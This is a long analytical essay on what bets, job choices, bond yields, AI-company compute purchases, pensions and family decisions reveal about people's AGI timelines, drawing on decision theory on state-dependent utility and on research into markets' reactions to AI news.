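A colleague who gives AGI a 20% chance, and values a dollar equally either way, would also pay up to 20 cents.

| | AGI by the end of 2035 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Value of a dollar to Ruth | 0.25 | 1 |
| Ruth's probability × value | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Colleague's probability | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Value of a dollar to the colleague | 1 | 1 |
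| Colleague's probability × value | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Their choices depend only on the ratio of the products, which is 1 to 4 for both. They would therefore make the same choice between any two bets on this event, and an observer who assumed that dollars keep their value would wrongly infer that Ruth's probability is 20%, like her colleague's. In general, if Ruth's probability is p and a dollar after AGI is worth k times as much to her as a dollar without it, such an observer would infer a probability of pk/(pk + 1 − p).

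Comparing the AGI ticket with a coin flip removed the effect of Ruth's caution about money, but it doesn't solve this problem. A prize from either ticket is worth less if AGI has arrived, and the AGI ticket pays *only* in that case. Ruth is therefore indifferent between the tickets when F(t) is 1/(1 + k), rather than 0.5.

| Value of a dollar after AGI, compared with no AGI | Credence her bets suggest for 2035 | Median her bets suggest |
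|---|---|---|
| Twice | 0.67 | Late 2031 |
| The same | 0.50 | End of 2035 |
| Half | 0.33 | Early 2046 |
| A quarter | 0.20 | End of 2060 |
| A tenth | 0.09 | None |

In the last row, she would choose the AGI ticket only if F(t) were above 0.91, but she gives AGI a 90% chance of ever arriving, so she would always take the coin. The observer would conclude that she thinks AGI will probably never come.

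### What Savage assumed

Economists call this state-dependent utility: the same prize is worth more or less depending on which event occurs. The conditions of Savage's theorem allow it. He proved that anyone who meets them has a unique probability function, but the function is unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state, which the conditions don't guarantee. They require Ruth to prefer more money to less whether or not AGI arrives, and to rank events in the same order of likelihood whatever the prize, and she does both.

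Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets out the algebra. Take Savage's formula for the expected utility of an act, Σ P(s) × u(f(s)), and suppose that P gives every state some probability. Replace P with any other such function Q, and multiply the utilities in each state by P(s)/Q(s). The Qs cancel:

Σ Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s)] × u(f(s)) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)).

Every act keeps the same expected utility, so Ruth's choices fit Q as well as they fit P. An observer who knew all her preferences about bets could still put her median at any date.

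In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point with two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the event. For AGI, the currencies could be dollars and hours on a computer chip. Say Ruth expects an hour to cost $2 at the end of 2035 without AGI and $8 with it. If dollars keep their value to her, her bets in dollars suggest her true credence of 50%. But her bets in hours suggest 80%, because an hour is worth four times as much to her if AGI has arrived. Both sets of bets meet Savage's conditions, and neither shows which currency keeps its value.

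The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the problem in letters to Savage, with the example of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Savage admitted that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along", according to *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025). In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) imagines four ways the man might value money if his wife died.

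| Husband | Value of $x if she dies | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | Contradictory beliefs |
| Ascetic | −x | That her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | That her death has a probability of zero |
| Downhearted | x/2 | That her death has a probability of 1/3, when he believes 1/2 |

An observer would notice the trouble with the cautious husband, because his choices break Savage's rule that the prize shouldn't affect which event a person would rather bet on. Suppose he can bet on his wife's death, which he considers 50% likely, or on an event with a 10% chance that can happen only if she lives. With a $100 prize he prefers the less likely event, because 0.10 × 100 is more than 0.50 × √100. With a $9 prize he prefers to bet on her death. The ascetic breaks another of Savage's conditions, since he prefers less money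 to more if his wife dies.

The devastated and downhearted husbands are the two who most resemble people thinking about AGI. They break none of the conditions, and their bets are consistent but give the wrong probabilities.

### Extinction and abundance

A person who expects AGI to kill everyone is in the devastated husband's position, since any winnings would be useless afterwards. They should pay nothing for a ticket on AGI by any date, unless it pays out in advance. Someone who thinks AGI might instead make everyone rich is like the downhearted husband, because an extra dollar matters less to people who already have plenty. Ruth's figure of a quarter could combine an even chance of extinction with a dollar worth half as much if people survive.

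Bets make people who fear AGI look as though they expect it later than they do, because winnings are worthless to them if AGI kills everyone. Suppose two people both give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, but one thinks it would be harmless and the other thinks it would be 90% likely to kill everyone. If money would otherwise keep its value, their bets suggest probabilities of 50% and 9%, respectively.

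Someone who considers AGI a disaster can still reveal the right probability through their choices, as long as an extra dollar would help them as much with AGI as without it. As Tsakas notes, adding a fixed amount of happiness or misery to a state doesn't change the inferred beliefs. But a person who expects AGI to take their job may need savings more if it arrives, rather than less, and the median inferred from their bets will then be too early.

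### Work that counts for more if AGI is early

People's choice of work tends to mislead observers in the opposite direction. In his reply to Toby Ord, Ryan Greenblatt urged most people to focus on short timelines. He thinks early AGI is likely, and puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. But his case also rests on leverage, his word for the extra good that work does if AGI is early.

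Suppose Ruth must choose between two jobs, one useful only if AGI arrives by the end of 2031 and the other only if it doesn't. If both jobs would do equal good in their own scenarios, taking the first implies that F(2031), her probability that AGI arrives by then, is at least 0.5. But if the first job would do twice as much good, the threshold falls to 0.33. Ruth's F(2031) is 0.34, so she prefers the first job. An observer who assumed the jobs would do equal good would put her median before the end of 2031, at least four years too early.

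Greenblatt adds that work aimed at short timelines is usually still useful if AGI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AGI comes sooner. If the early job would still do half as much good as the late one when AGI is late, the early job is the better choice whenever F(2031) is above 0.20. Someone at that threshold who assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI would have a median of 2042.

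Leverage is another form of state-dependent utility, but it affects the value of an hour's work rather than a dollar. Ruth's job now suggests a median before the end of 2031, while her bets suggest 2060 if money would be worth a quarter as much after AGI. One distribution, with a median of 2035, explains both, although an observer might call her incoherent.

### Impatience, hedges and salaries

Impatience can look just like short timelines. Suppose someone is sure that AGI will never arrive, but values a reward 5% less for every year they have to wait. A patient person would value delayed rewards in the same way if they saw a 5% chance of AGI each year and expected it to make the reward worthless. The patient person's median would be 13.5 years away. An observer who assumed patience would therefore wrongly infer a median of mid-2040 for the first person. One check is whether the person was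 already this impatient before they took AGI seriously.

People also use bets as insurance. The LessWrong post *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* quotes the economics blogger Noah Smith, who points out that a bet's risk depends on what else a person owns. Suppose a programmer whose utility is the square root of their wealth will have $100,000 at the end of 2035 without AGI, but only $25,000 with it. An extra dollar is then worth twice as much to them if AGI comes. An investor with the same utility function and shares in AI companies will have $100,000 without AGI and $400,000 with it, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if AGI comes. If both give AGI a 50% chance, someone inferring their probabilities from small bets would get 67% for the programmer and 33% for the investor.

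Risk aversion is easier to correct when the event doesn't change what money is worth. *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency* gives a way to measure how someone values different sums without knowing their beliefs. The method finds the sum that lies halfway in value between two others, and checks that bets on different events give the same sum. For someone who values money by its square root, $25 lies halfway between $0 and $100. But if AGI made every sum worth a quarter as much, $25 would still lie halfway, so this check would not detect the distortion in Ruth's bets.

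Salaries, reputation and friends also affect choices. Suppose that each of Ruth's two jobs is worth 10 in its own scenario and nothing in the other, with no difference in leverage. She should take the early job only if F(2031) is at least 0.50. If the early job has a higher salary, and the difference is worth 3 to her, the threshold falls to 0.35. If her friends all expect AGI soon, and their approval is worth another 3, it falls to 0.20. An observer can look up the salaries but will have trouble measuring the approval.

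### Attempts to separate beliefs from values

For some purposes the observer doesn't need to separate them. Someone who only wants to predict Ruth's next bet can use the 20%, because it fits her betting as well as the truth does. But the 20% misleads anyone who wants to know her median or rely on her as an expert on AGI.

Savage's solution was to describe outcomes more fully, so that "$50 and the operation has succeeded" differs from "$50 and the operation has failed". But his theory covers even absurd acts, so the husband would have to rank an act that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation has failed.

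Schmeidler, Karni and Vind's *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983) instead adds preferences based on hypothetical probabilities. An observer might ask Ruth to suppose that AGI has exactly a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, and to choose between $100 if it does and $25 if it doesn't. Her own forecast doesn't affect this choice, so if she is indifferent, a dollar must be worth a quarter as much to her after AGI. The observer can then correct her real bets for this difference and recover her credence of 50%.

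*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that this system depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Karni and Schmeidler designed another system, without Vind, that does guarantee one, and *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises it. But Baccelli observes that this second system relies on comparisons such as "$100 and AGI has arrived" against "$25 and it has not". Nobody can offer Ruth that choice, so the observer has to take her word for what she would prefer. If she says that no sum matters to her after AGI, the observer learns why she won't bet on it, but still can't calculate how likely she thinks it is.

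Tsakas has a method that needs only bets. In his example, a woman's husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. If money were worth the same to her whether or not he recovered, her insurance choices would suggest that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. Tsakas instead has her bet on whether her husband received a new drug or a placebo in a trial that gave him an even chance of each. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he took, so a dollar is worth the same to her whichever answer is right.

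Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that he had the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he doesn't. Half of all patients get the drug and half get the placebo, so her overall chance that he had the drug must be 50%. That requires her to give recovery a 25% chance. If he recovers, she thinks there is a 20% chance that he had the placebo, so she gives a 5% chance to his having the placebo and recovering. Since he had a 50% chance of getting the placebo, she must give him a 10% chance of recovering without the drug. Her insurance choices suggested 90% because money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

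For AGI, an organiser could show Ruth the sentence "AGI will arrive by the end of 2035" and tell her that it is equally likely to have come from a real expert or a coin toss. She would then make two bets on its source, one that counts only if AGI arrives by then and one that counts only if it doesn't. If her bets imply a 60% chance of a real expert in the first case and 33% in the second, the same arithmetic shows that her credence in AGI by 2035 was 50% before she saw the sentence.

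With this method, the observer must assume that Ruth accepts the stated odds, learns nothing from a coin toss, and won't care where the sentence came from once she knows what happened. Her bets can't confirm these assumptions, but they are all easier to believe than the assumption that AGI won't change the value of money. The method also requires a willing participant, and it fails for someone who is sure that AGI would kill them, because they have no reason to think about a bet that counts only if AGI arrives.

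Baccelli thinks that choices alone can't reveal the beliefs of people who maximise expected utility and can't influence the event. He once argued that this held for everyone who can't influence the event, but his 2019 paper finds exceptions among people who don't maximise expected utility. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff, like some of the players with Ellsberg's urn, may use a different probability function for each bet. If the functions vary enough, only one set of beliefs fits all the bets, provided that the value of money in each state doesn't depend on which bet the person takes. So an observer might find Ruth's beliefs easier to infer if her credences were imprecise, but would then struggle to distinguish those beliefs from a dislike of unknown odds.

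### When people make mistakes

So far Ruth has chosen well, given what she believes and wants, but real people procrastinate, copy their friends and underestimate how long things take. When Ruth accepted the eight-year project in the previous section, her choice implied a median after 2034. But if she wrongly expected to finish in four years, her choice limits only F(2030), and her median could be as early as 2031.

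In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study this problem for AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So even an observer who knew what Ruth would do in every possible situation couldn't rule out any account of what she wants.

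Scientists usually deal with a surplus of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces the same behaviour whatever they want.
- They are perfectly rational, and what they want at each moment is to do exactly what they are doing.
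- They are perfectly *irrational*, and want to avoid everything they do.

The true explanation of a person's behaviour always has an alternative of about the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite and always acts against their own wishes. These results assume a reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, informally and without proof, that any sensible explanation of a human being is longer than the absurd ones.

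One of their examples involves beliefs as well as desires. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if he holds the last two tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has concluded that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by losing, and believes from his manner that he does have them. Her call fits both explanations, although her beliefs and aims in one are the opposite of those in the other.

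Explanations that nobody would take seriously, such as that Ruth is trying to ruin her own career, matter less for timelines than ordinary ones. If she turns down a long project, she may expect AGI soon, be impatient, or be putting off hard work. A preference for simpler explanations doesn't help much in choosing between these.

### Which assumptions help, and whether Ruth can supply them

The observer needs at least one assumption about values or mistakes that doesn't come from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions", and think people must share many of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational. A common one is that people usually choose better options over worse ones and make their mistakes at random. The observer can then average out the mistakes over many choices. Averaging doesn't work if Ruth *always* underestimates how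 long projects take. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimated them together with the person's preferences.

The observer can also assume a range for how much a dollar is worth after AGI, instead of an exact value. Suppose Ruth's bets suggest a credence of 50%, and a dollar after AGI is worth between half and twice as much to her as a dollar without it. Her true credence is then between 33% and 67%. Knowing only the direction of the distortion still puts a limit on her median. If a dollar is worth no more to her after AGI than without it, and her bets suggest a median of 2060, her true median is 2060 or earlier.

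Choices that go against a known distortion are the best evidence. If someone bets at even odds that AGI will arrive by 2035, even though the winnings would be worth less if it did, they must think it more likely than not. Similarly, if someone chooses a job suited to late AGI over one suited to early AGI at the same salary, even though work on early AGI does more good, they must think AGI will probably be late.

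Ruth could supply some of the missing information herself, since she knows better than anyone what she would do with money after AGI and why she took her job. The decision theorist Robert Nau goes further, holding that we can learn a person's true probabilities only from what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann are more doubtful about what people say of themselves. They cite evidence that people overlook their own biases and that their accounts of their values change with the order of the questions. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with people about Allais's problem in 1974, some changed their minds about which choice was rational.

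People's stated beliefs can also differ from the ones they act on. Greenblatt says openly that the probabilities he states are usually closer to his own view before he takes other experts' opinions into account. He does this to avoid "deference cascades", in which people defer to one another's numbers and count the same opinion several times. When he includes those opinions, his distribution is a little wider and has a later median. Someone who knew only his stated numbers would therefore be slightly wrong about the beliefs behind his choices.

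Talking is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it, and the observer must assume that Ruth is honest and knows what she believes. That assumption is usually safer than assuming that money will keep its value after AGI. But an observer who trusts her that far could ask for her median directly and use her choices to check it. If she says 2035 and her bets suggest 2060, the observer should then ask what she thinks a dollar will be worth after AGI.

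## What do savings, company spending and interest rates imply about AI dates?

An observer can ask Ruth what she expects a dollar to be worth after AGI, but nobody can interview the millions of people whose choices determine interest rates. Anyone inferring a forecast from those rates therefore has to assume an answer, usually that an extra dollar will be worth very little because people will be either rich or dead.

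*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues on this basis that long-term interest rates can help forecast AI. It considers only AI that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or causes human extinction.

### Why riches and extinction both raise interest rates

The real interest rate is what lenders earn above inflation. In a standard economic model, with extinction risk as a separate term, it is roughly

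r = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth) + annual extinction risk.

Suppose Ruth expects to consume 10% more next year than this year. With an aversion of 1, an extra dollar next year is worth about 10% less to her than a dollar now. She won't lend unless she earns about 10%, plus something for her impatience. If everyone expects the same growth, borrowers have to pay that rate. A rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% therefore adds eight percentage points to the interest rate.

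A 2% annual risk of extinction adds about two percentage points to interest rates, because lenders have a 2% chance each year of not being alive to collect. If extinction within a year were 50% likely, someone lending $10 would want $20 back, which is an interest rate of 100%.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Rapid growth would raise companies' profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would make future profits worth less today. Extinction risk lowers share prices, so good and bad expectations about AI could cancel out.

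Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked government bonds to check the link between real interest rates and growth. In data from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, starting between 1985 and 1999, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The periods overlap and the four economies move together, so the graphs contain fewer independent observations than they appear to. The 2023 paper adds inflation forecasts from 89 countries and reports a similar link. But these results concern ordinary growth, and applying them to growth of 30% a year relies heavily on the model.

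In their original forum post, Chow and colleagues calculated how much various timelines should raise the 30-year real rate. They assumed a 15% chance that transformative AI would cause extinction, and 30% annual growth if it didn't.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (based on Cotra's 2022 forecast) | About 3 points |
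| 50% by 2032, with the same yearly chance afterwards | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027, with the same yearly chance afterwards | 13.0 points |

The actual 30-year rate in the US was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and real rates in their data had never exceeded 5%. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years. Raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% moved the predicted rate under Cotra's timelines only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

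### What a 30-year yield can show

A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until it pays out. A bond that pays $1 in 30 years is almost worthless to its owner if AGI has by then killed everyone or made everyone extremely rich. If F(30) is the chance of AGI within 30 years, the prospect of AGI therefore cuts the bond's price to roughly 1 − F(30) of what it would otherwise be. Spread over 30 years, this raises the yield by about

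−ln(1 − F(30)) / 30.

A 50% chance of AGI within ten years, with the same yearly chance afterwards, means an 87.5% chance within 30 years. The formula gives a rise of 6.9 points, close to the 6.5 in the table. (The table's figure is lower because AGI that arrives just before the bond pays out has no time to make anyone rich.)

The formula contains F(30) but not the median. Suppose everyone is certain that AGI would be fatal. A 60% chance of AGI within the next year and none afterwards would raise the 30-year yield by about three points, and so would a 60% chance spread evenly over 30 years. The median is less than a year away in the first case and 25 years away in the second. Yields on shorter bonds would help distinguish the two cases, much as several projects of different lengths narrowed the range for Ruth's median.

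A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows what the yield would be without any prospect of AGI. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin gave the 30-year real rate as 2.75% on 31 March 2026. That was the highest in 20 or 25 years, though he considered it within historical norms.

We can turn this figure into a limit on F(t). Suppose AGI arrives by March 2046 and people survive. Ten years of 30% growth would then make them about 11 times as rich by 2056 as ten years of 2% growth, so with an aversion of 1 a dollar would be worth at most 9% as much to them. If they didn't survive, it would be worth nothing. If the yield without AGI would have been n, the chance of AGI by March 2046 can be no more than

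[1 − ((1 + n) / 1.0275)³⁰] / 0.91.

| 30-year yield without any prospect of AGI | Highest chance of AGI by March 2046 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 |
| 0.7% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.44 |
| 2% | 0.22 |
| 2.75% | 0 |

The bond market's median AGI date is later than 2046 if yields without AGI would have been above 0.7%, their average for 2022. Yields began that year below zero. Someone who thinks 2022 yields were normal, and that AI explains the whole rise since then, could infer a median of about 2046 from bond yields. Halperin thinks the rise probably came from monetary policy and the fight against inflation. In that case, the market's median would be much later.

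Ruth gives AGI a 76% chance by the end of 2056. If all investors shared her forecast, and expected either riches or extinction, the 30-year yield should be almost five percentage points higher than without AGI. For the yield to be 2.75%, it would have to be about −2% without AGI. The UK sold a 50-year bond at −2.4% in 2021, but −2% seems very low for the US in 2026. Either investors on the whole don't share Ruth's forecast, or they expect AGI to change their lives much less than the model assumes.

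### Who sets the price

The limits in the table depend on AGI making savers either rich or dead. People who expect it to take their jobs and leave them poorer have a reason to save more, which lowers interest rates. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy investors have more influence on market prices, so the expectations of those who stand to gain should dominate. They also doubt that an economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting. The second reply seems weaker, because the fear of being left out is enough to make people want some savings.

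Uncertainty has a similar effect. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, used investment in AI to estimate expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with large risks. Under the simple formula, a rise in growth from 2% to 7% should add five percentage points to interest rates. In their model, the rate on safe bonds rises by only about half a point, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three. If they are right, a modest yield is compatible with a much higher chance of rapid growth than the table allows.

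*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that growth "is not really one thing". It can mean more of the goods people already have, or new goods that nobody can buy yet. Someone who expected AI to produce a treatment that added thirty healthy years of life might save a lot to afford it, even if they expected to be rich.

A few investors who are sure that AGI is coming may not be able to move bond prices. They could bet that yields will rise, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has said he did. If long-term yields rose by three percentage points, a bond fund with an average wait of 20 years for payment would lose about 60% of its value, and people who had bet against it would profit. But they would profit only once other investors had changed their minds. They might have to hold the bet for years and take losses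 in the meantime, and if everyone else noticed AGI only as it killed them, the bet would never pay.

Chow and colleagues answer that this last worry applies only if AI takes off very suddenly. They also suggest borrowing now and spending the money before AGI arrives, a bet that doesn't depend on other investors. This works in principle, but few people can borrow for 30 years on terms close to the US government's. An investor with short timelines and an ordinary income may have no good way to act on them in the bond market. So low yields are decent evidence that the owners of most of the world's wealth aren't preparing for explosive growth or extinction within 20 years, but much weaker evidence about what well-informed people believe.

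### Bond yields when new models come out

Measuring how yields change when AI news arrives avoids having to guess what yields would be without AGI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for US government bonds. According to MIT Sloan, the 2025 version covered 15 dates on which five AI companies released major models. A July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. To test whether the yield changes could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared them with changes for random dates in the same calendar years.

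Yields fell around the releases of new models, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases made investors expect riches or extinction sooner. Andrews and Farboodi also found that the falls were concentrated around releases after which the median date for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, moved earlier. Around the other releases, yields changed less, and the changes weren't statistically significant.

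In a simple model, the average release lowered either investors' expected growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points a year or their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. The extreme-outcome interpretation is hard to believe if the effects were permanent. Thirty releases would have lowered the estimate by 2.9 points, so investors must have started with an annual chance of at least 2.9%, or nearly 60% over 30 years. Yet the 30-year real yield at the end of 2022 was only 1.6%, less than that risk alone should have added.

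Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI may benefit shareholders at the expense of people who hold safe bonds, or enrich people who save most of their income. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether falling yields mean that investors expect less growth. According to Andrews and Farboodi, they argue that AI improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. That would make sense if investors care about who gets the gains from AI as well as how large they are.

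In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) asked whether AI news explains why long-run real rates have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They took four estimates of the rate investors expect five to ten years ahead and added up the changes in the three-day windows around AI releases. All four estimates fell in those windows, by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. This counts against reading the recent rise in yields as a sign that investors now expect AGI sooner. It isn't independent confirmation of Andrews and Farboodi, because Christensen and Rudebusch followed them in using release dates.

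These studies are good evidence that bond investors react to AI. We can't infer an arrival date from them, because the same fall in yields could reflect either faster or slower expected growth.

### What Anthropic's purchases reveal

AI companies know much more about AI than most bondholders do, and they have to order computing power a year or two before they can use it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had roughly a 50/50 hunch that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would take one to three years to arrive. He was at least 95% confident that it would arrive within ten. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power.

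Amodei answered that being slightly wrong about timing could destroy the company. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion after one year and $1 trillion after two, in December 2027. If Anthropic ordered enough computing power to match $1 trillion in revenue but took in only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Fivefold annual growth would bring in only $250 billion.

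He was also less sure about revenue than about the technology. Even after the geniuses existed, drug companies would have to run trials and factories would have to make the drugs. He thought trillions in revenue could arrive one or two years later, or conceivably five.

His answer makes sense as decision theory. Suppose the trillion-dollar order would make Anthropic one and a half times as valuable as a smaller order would if the demand came in time, and bankrupt it otherwise. Anthropic should then refuse unless it is at least two-thirds sure of the demand. Someone who thought a trillion dollars of revenue by the end of 2027 was 60% likely would have a median forecast before that date but should still refuse. If the larger order would add only a tenth to the company's value, Anthropic should refuse at any probability below about 91%. Amodei did question how much more a company would gain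 from spending $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion.

Patel suggested that Anthropic's spending would suit someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei denied holding that view and said he found it hard to imagine the industry not earning trillions before 2030. Anthropic's refusal to spend more fits either belief, so both could be right.

Anthropic's actual purchases are more informative. The Decoder reported in 2025 that Amodei said the company wanted to be confident it could pay for its computing power "even in the 10th percentile" scenario. By the E/(E + L) formula, a company that bought exactly enough to meet 10th-percentile demand would be treating a dollar of unused computing power as nine times as costly as a dollar of missed demand.

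If demand is low, revenue comes late, so a low quantile for demand is a high quantile for dates. Suppose Anthropic signs a contract it can afford only if its revenue reaches $200 billion by the end of 2027 (the figure is invented). Under Amodei's rule, the company must think this at least 90% likely, so its median date for $200 billion in revenue is before the end of 2027, and probably a good deal earlier. The contract puts no limit on its median date for $1 trillion in revenue, or for the country of geniuses. To work out how much revenue the contract required, outsiders would also need to know Anthropic's profit margins and how much it could raise from investors.

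The whole industry's purchases don't imply a date either. Amodei guessed that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, and that tripling every year would bring this to about 300 gigawatts in 2029, at a cost of several trillion dollars a year. But the later purchases are only forecast, and companies can cancel them. Wachter and Wachter's scenarios, which draw on both investment data and industry forecasts, imply a total of anywhere from 5 to 58 percentage points of extra economic growth by 2030.

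### Saving for retirement

The interest-rate argument assumes that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues reviewed some evidence for this from the Cold War, when people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. But they see severe limitations in this research, one being that most people might survive a nuclear war and badly need their savings.

They put more trust in studies of individual life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there could expect to live longer, and they saved more and spent more on education. Huntington's disease typically shortens life to about 60 years, and people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. So how long people expect to live changes what they do, but it is still hard to work out from someone's savings when they expect AI to arrive.

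Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article in The Atlantic, drew attention to AI researchers who don't save for retirement. This sounds like a sign of extremely short timelines, but it needn't be. Take a 35-year-old who will retire at the end of 2056. At 2.75% a year above inflation, $1 saved now will be worth $2.26 by then. Suppose money is equally useful to this person at both ages, unless AGI arrives first and makes savings worthless. The decision then shows the following:

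| Situation | What not saving shows about F(2056) |
|---|---|
| Patient saver | At least 0.56 |
| Patient saver whose employer doubles the contribution | At least 0.78 |
| Saver who values money 2% less for each year of waiting | At least 0.20 |

The first two imply a median before the end of 2056, which is not a radical forecast. The third does not limit the median. Ruth, at 0.76, should skip an ordinary pension but would just about accept one that her employer doubled. A researcher with no pension may still have savings, such as shares in an AI company.

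Pension decisions also depend more on the late part of a distribution than on its median. After seeing Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's video generator Sora, one person commenting on the EA Forum post *No one in my org puts money in their pension* regretted having paid into a pension. They said their median had moved less than "the tail end". Someone's F(2056) could rise from 0.6 to 0.9 while their median stayed at 2040, and only the higher figure would justify giving up a generous pension.

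Short timelines might even be a reason to save more. *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, another EA Forum post, mentions people who recommend this, and claims that the stock market hasn't yet priced in short timelines. Somebody who expects AGI to end paid work but leave property rights intact would also want to own as much as possible beforehand. An observer who doesn't know what outcome a person expects from AGI can't tell whether a large pension means the person expects it early or late.

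### Having another child

People who take AI seriously sometimes say that their decisions about having children depend on their timelines. One reader of Cotra's report wrote that they would have another child if their timeline went back up to 30 years, and that they would have stayed childless if it had been 10 years when they were deciding three years earlier. Their choices are unusually informative because they stated these thresholds. Having the first child showed that their timeline was then longer than 10 years, and not having another showed that it was now shorter than 30.

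Daniel Kokotajlo has given a similar explanation for not having a second child. He said his probability of AGI by 2040 had gone from 30% to over 70%, and later higher still. His threshold was therefore between 30% and the higher figure. An observer who knew only that range could infer from his decision that F(2040) was above 0.30, but not that his median was before 2040. He also said it mattered whether a child would interfere with work on reducing AI risk, so someone with the same forecast and a different job might have decided differently.

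Family plans reveal very little without explanations like these. In the same discussion, someone who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for four years and counted themselves among the most pessimistic forecasters said they were having a child that year. They rejected the idea that a happy childhood needs a long future to be worthwhile. A few good years may be enough for a parent who thinks this way, so having a child doesn't show that they expect AGI to take more than ten years.

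## What median did Yudkowsky's own conduct imply?

In 2021 Yudkowsky conceded that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. Four years later a critic estimated a narrower range, 2028 to 2030, from his bets and public remarks.

The argument started in December, when, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy of letting bad timelines control its funding. His main example was Cotra's median of around 2050. A commenter replied that it wasn't obvious that her timelines looked worse in hindsight than his, and guessed that her 2020 views implied a median of about 2056 for AI that could kill everyone and then run the economy by itself. Yudkowsky had never published a forecast, so the commenter relied on a bet he made in 2017 and a tweet from 2022, and admitted that both were partly jokes. By this estimate, Yudkowsky's forecast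 would prove more accurate than Cotra's if such AI arrived before 2037, which the commenter thought about 55% likely.

Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of things that are wrong. By his own account, he had told Cotra that neither of them knew the date and that her premises were plainly wrong, but that if she insisted on his "being Bayesian" and saying which way she had erred, her timelines were too long. The commenter didn't accept that Yudkowsky had only said "I don't know", because besides making the bet and posting the tweet, he had fiercely attacked the 2050 forecasts and hardly ever criticised very short ones.

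### The direction of the error

Another commenter asked why Yudkowsky had told Cotra her timelines were too long, when he could instead have rejected her argument by predicting that if AGI did come late, it wouldn't be for her reasons. Yudkowsky answered that when someone modestly offers their best estimate and he calls it invalid, there is "a certain justice" in their asking in which direction he thinks it is wrong.

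Yudkowsky revealed something about his own median when he told Cotra that 2050 was too late. Someone with a median of 2060 could reject all of Cotra's premises, but couldn't honestly tell her that. His answer therefore implies that he thought AI was more likely than not to arrive by 2050, or F(2050) > 0.5. He conceded the same in 2021, except that he included the word "well".

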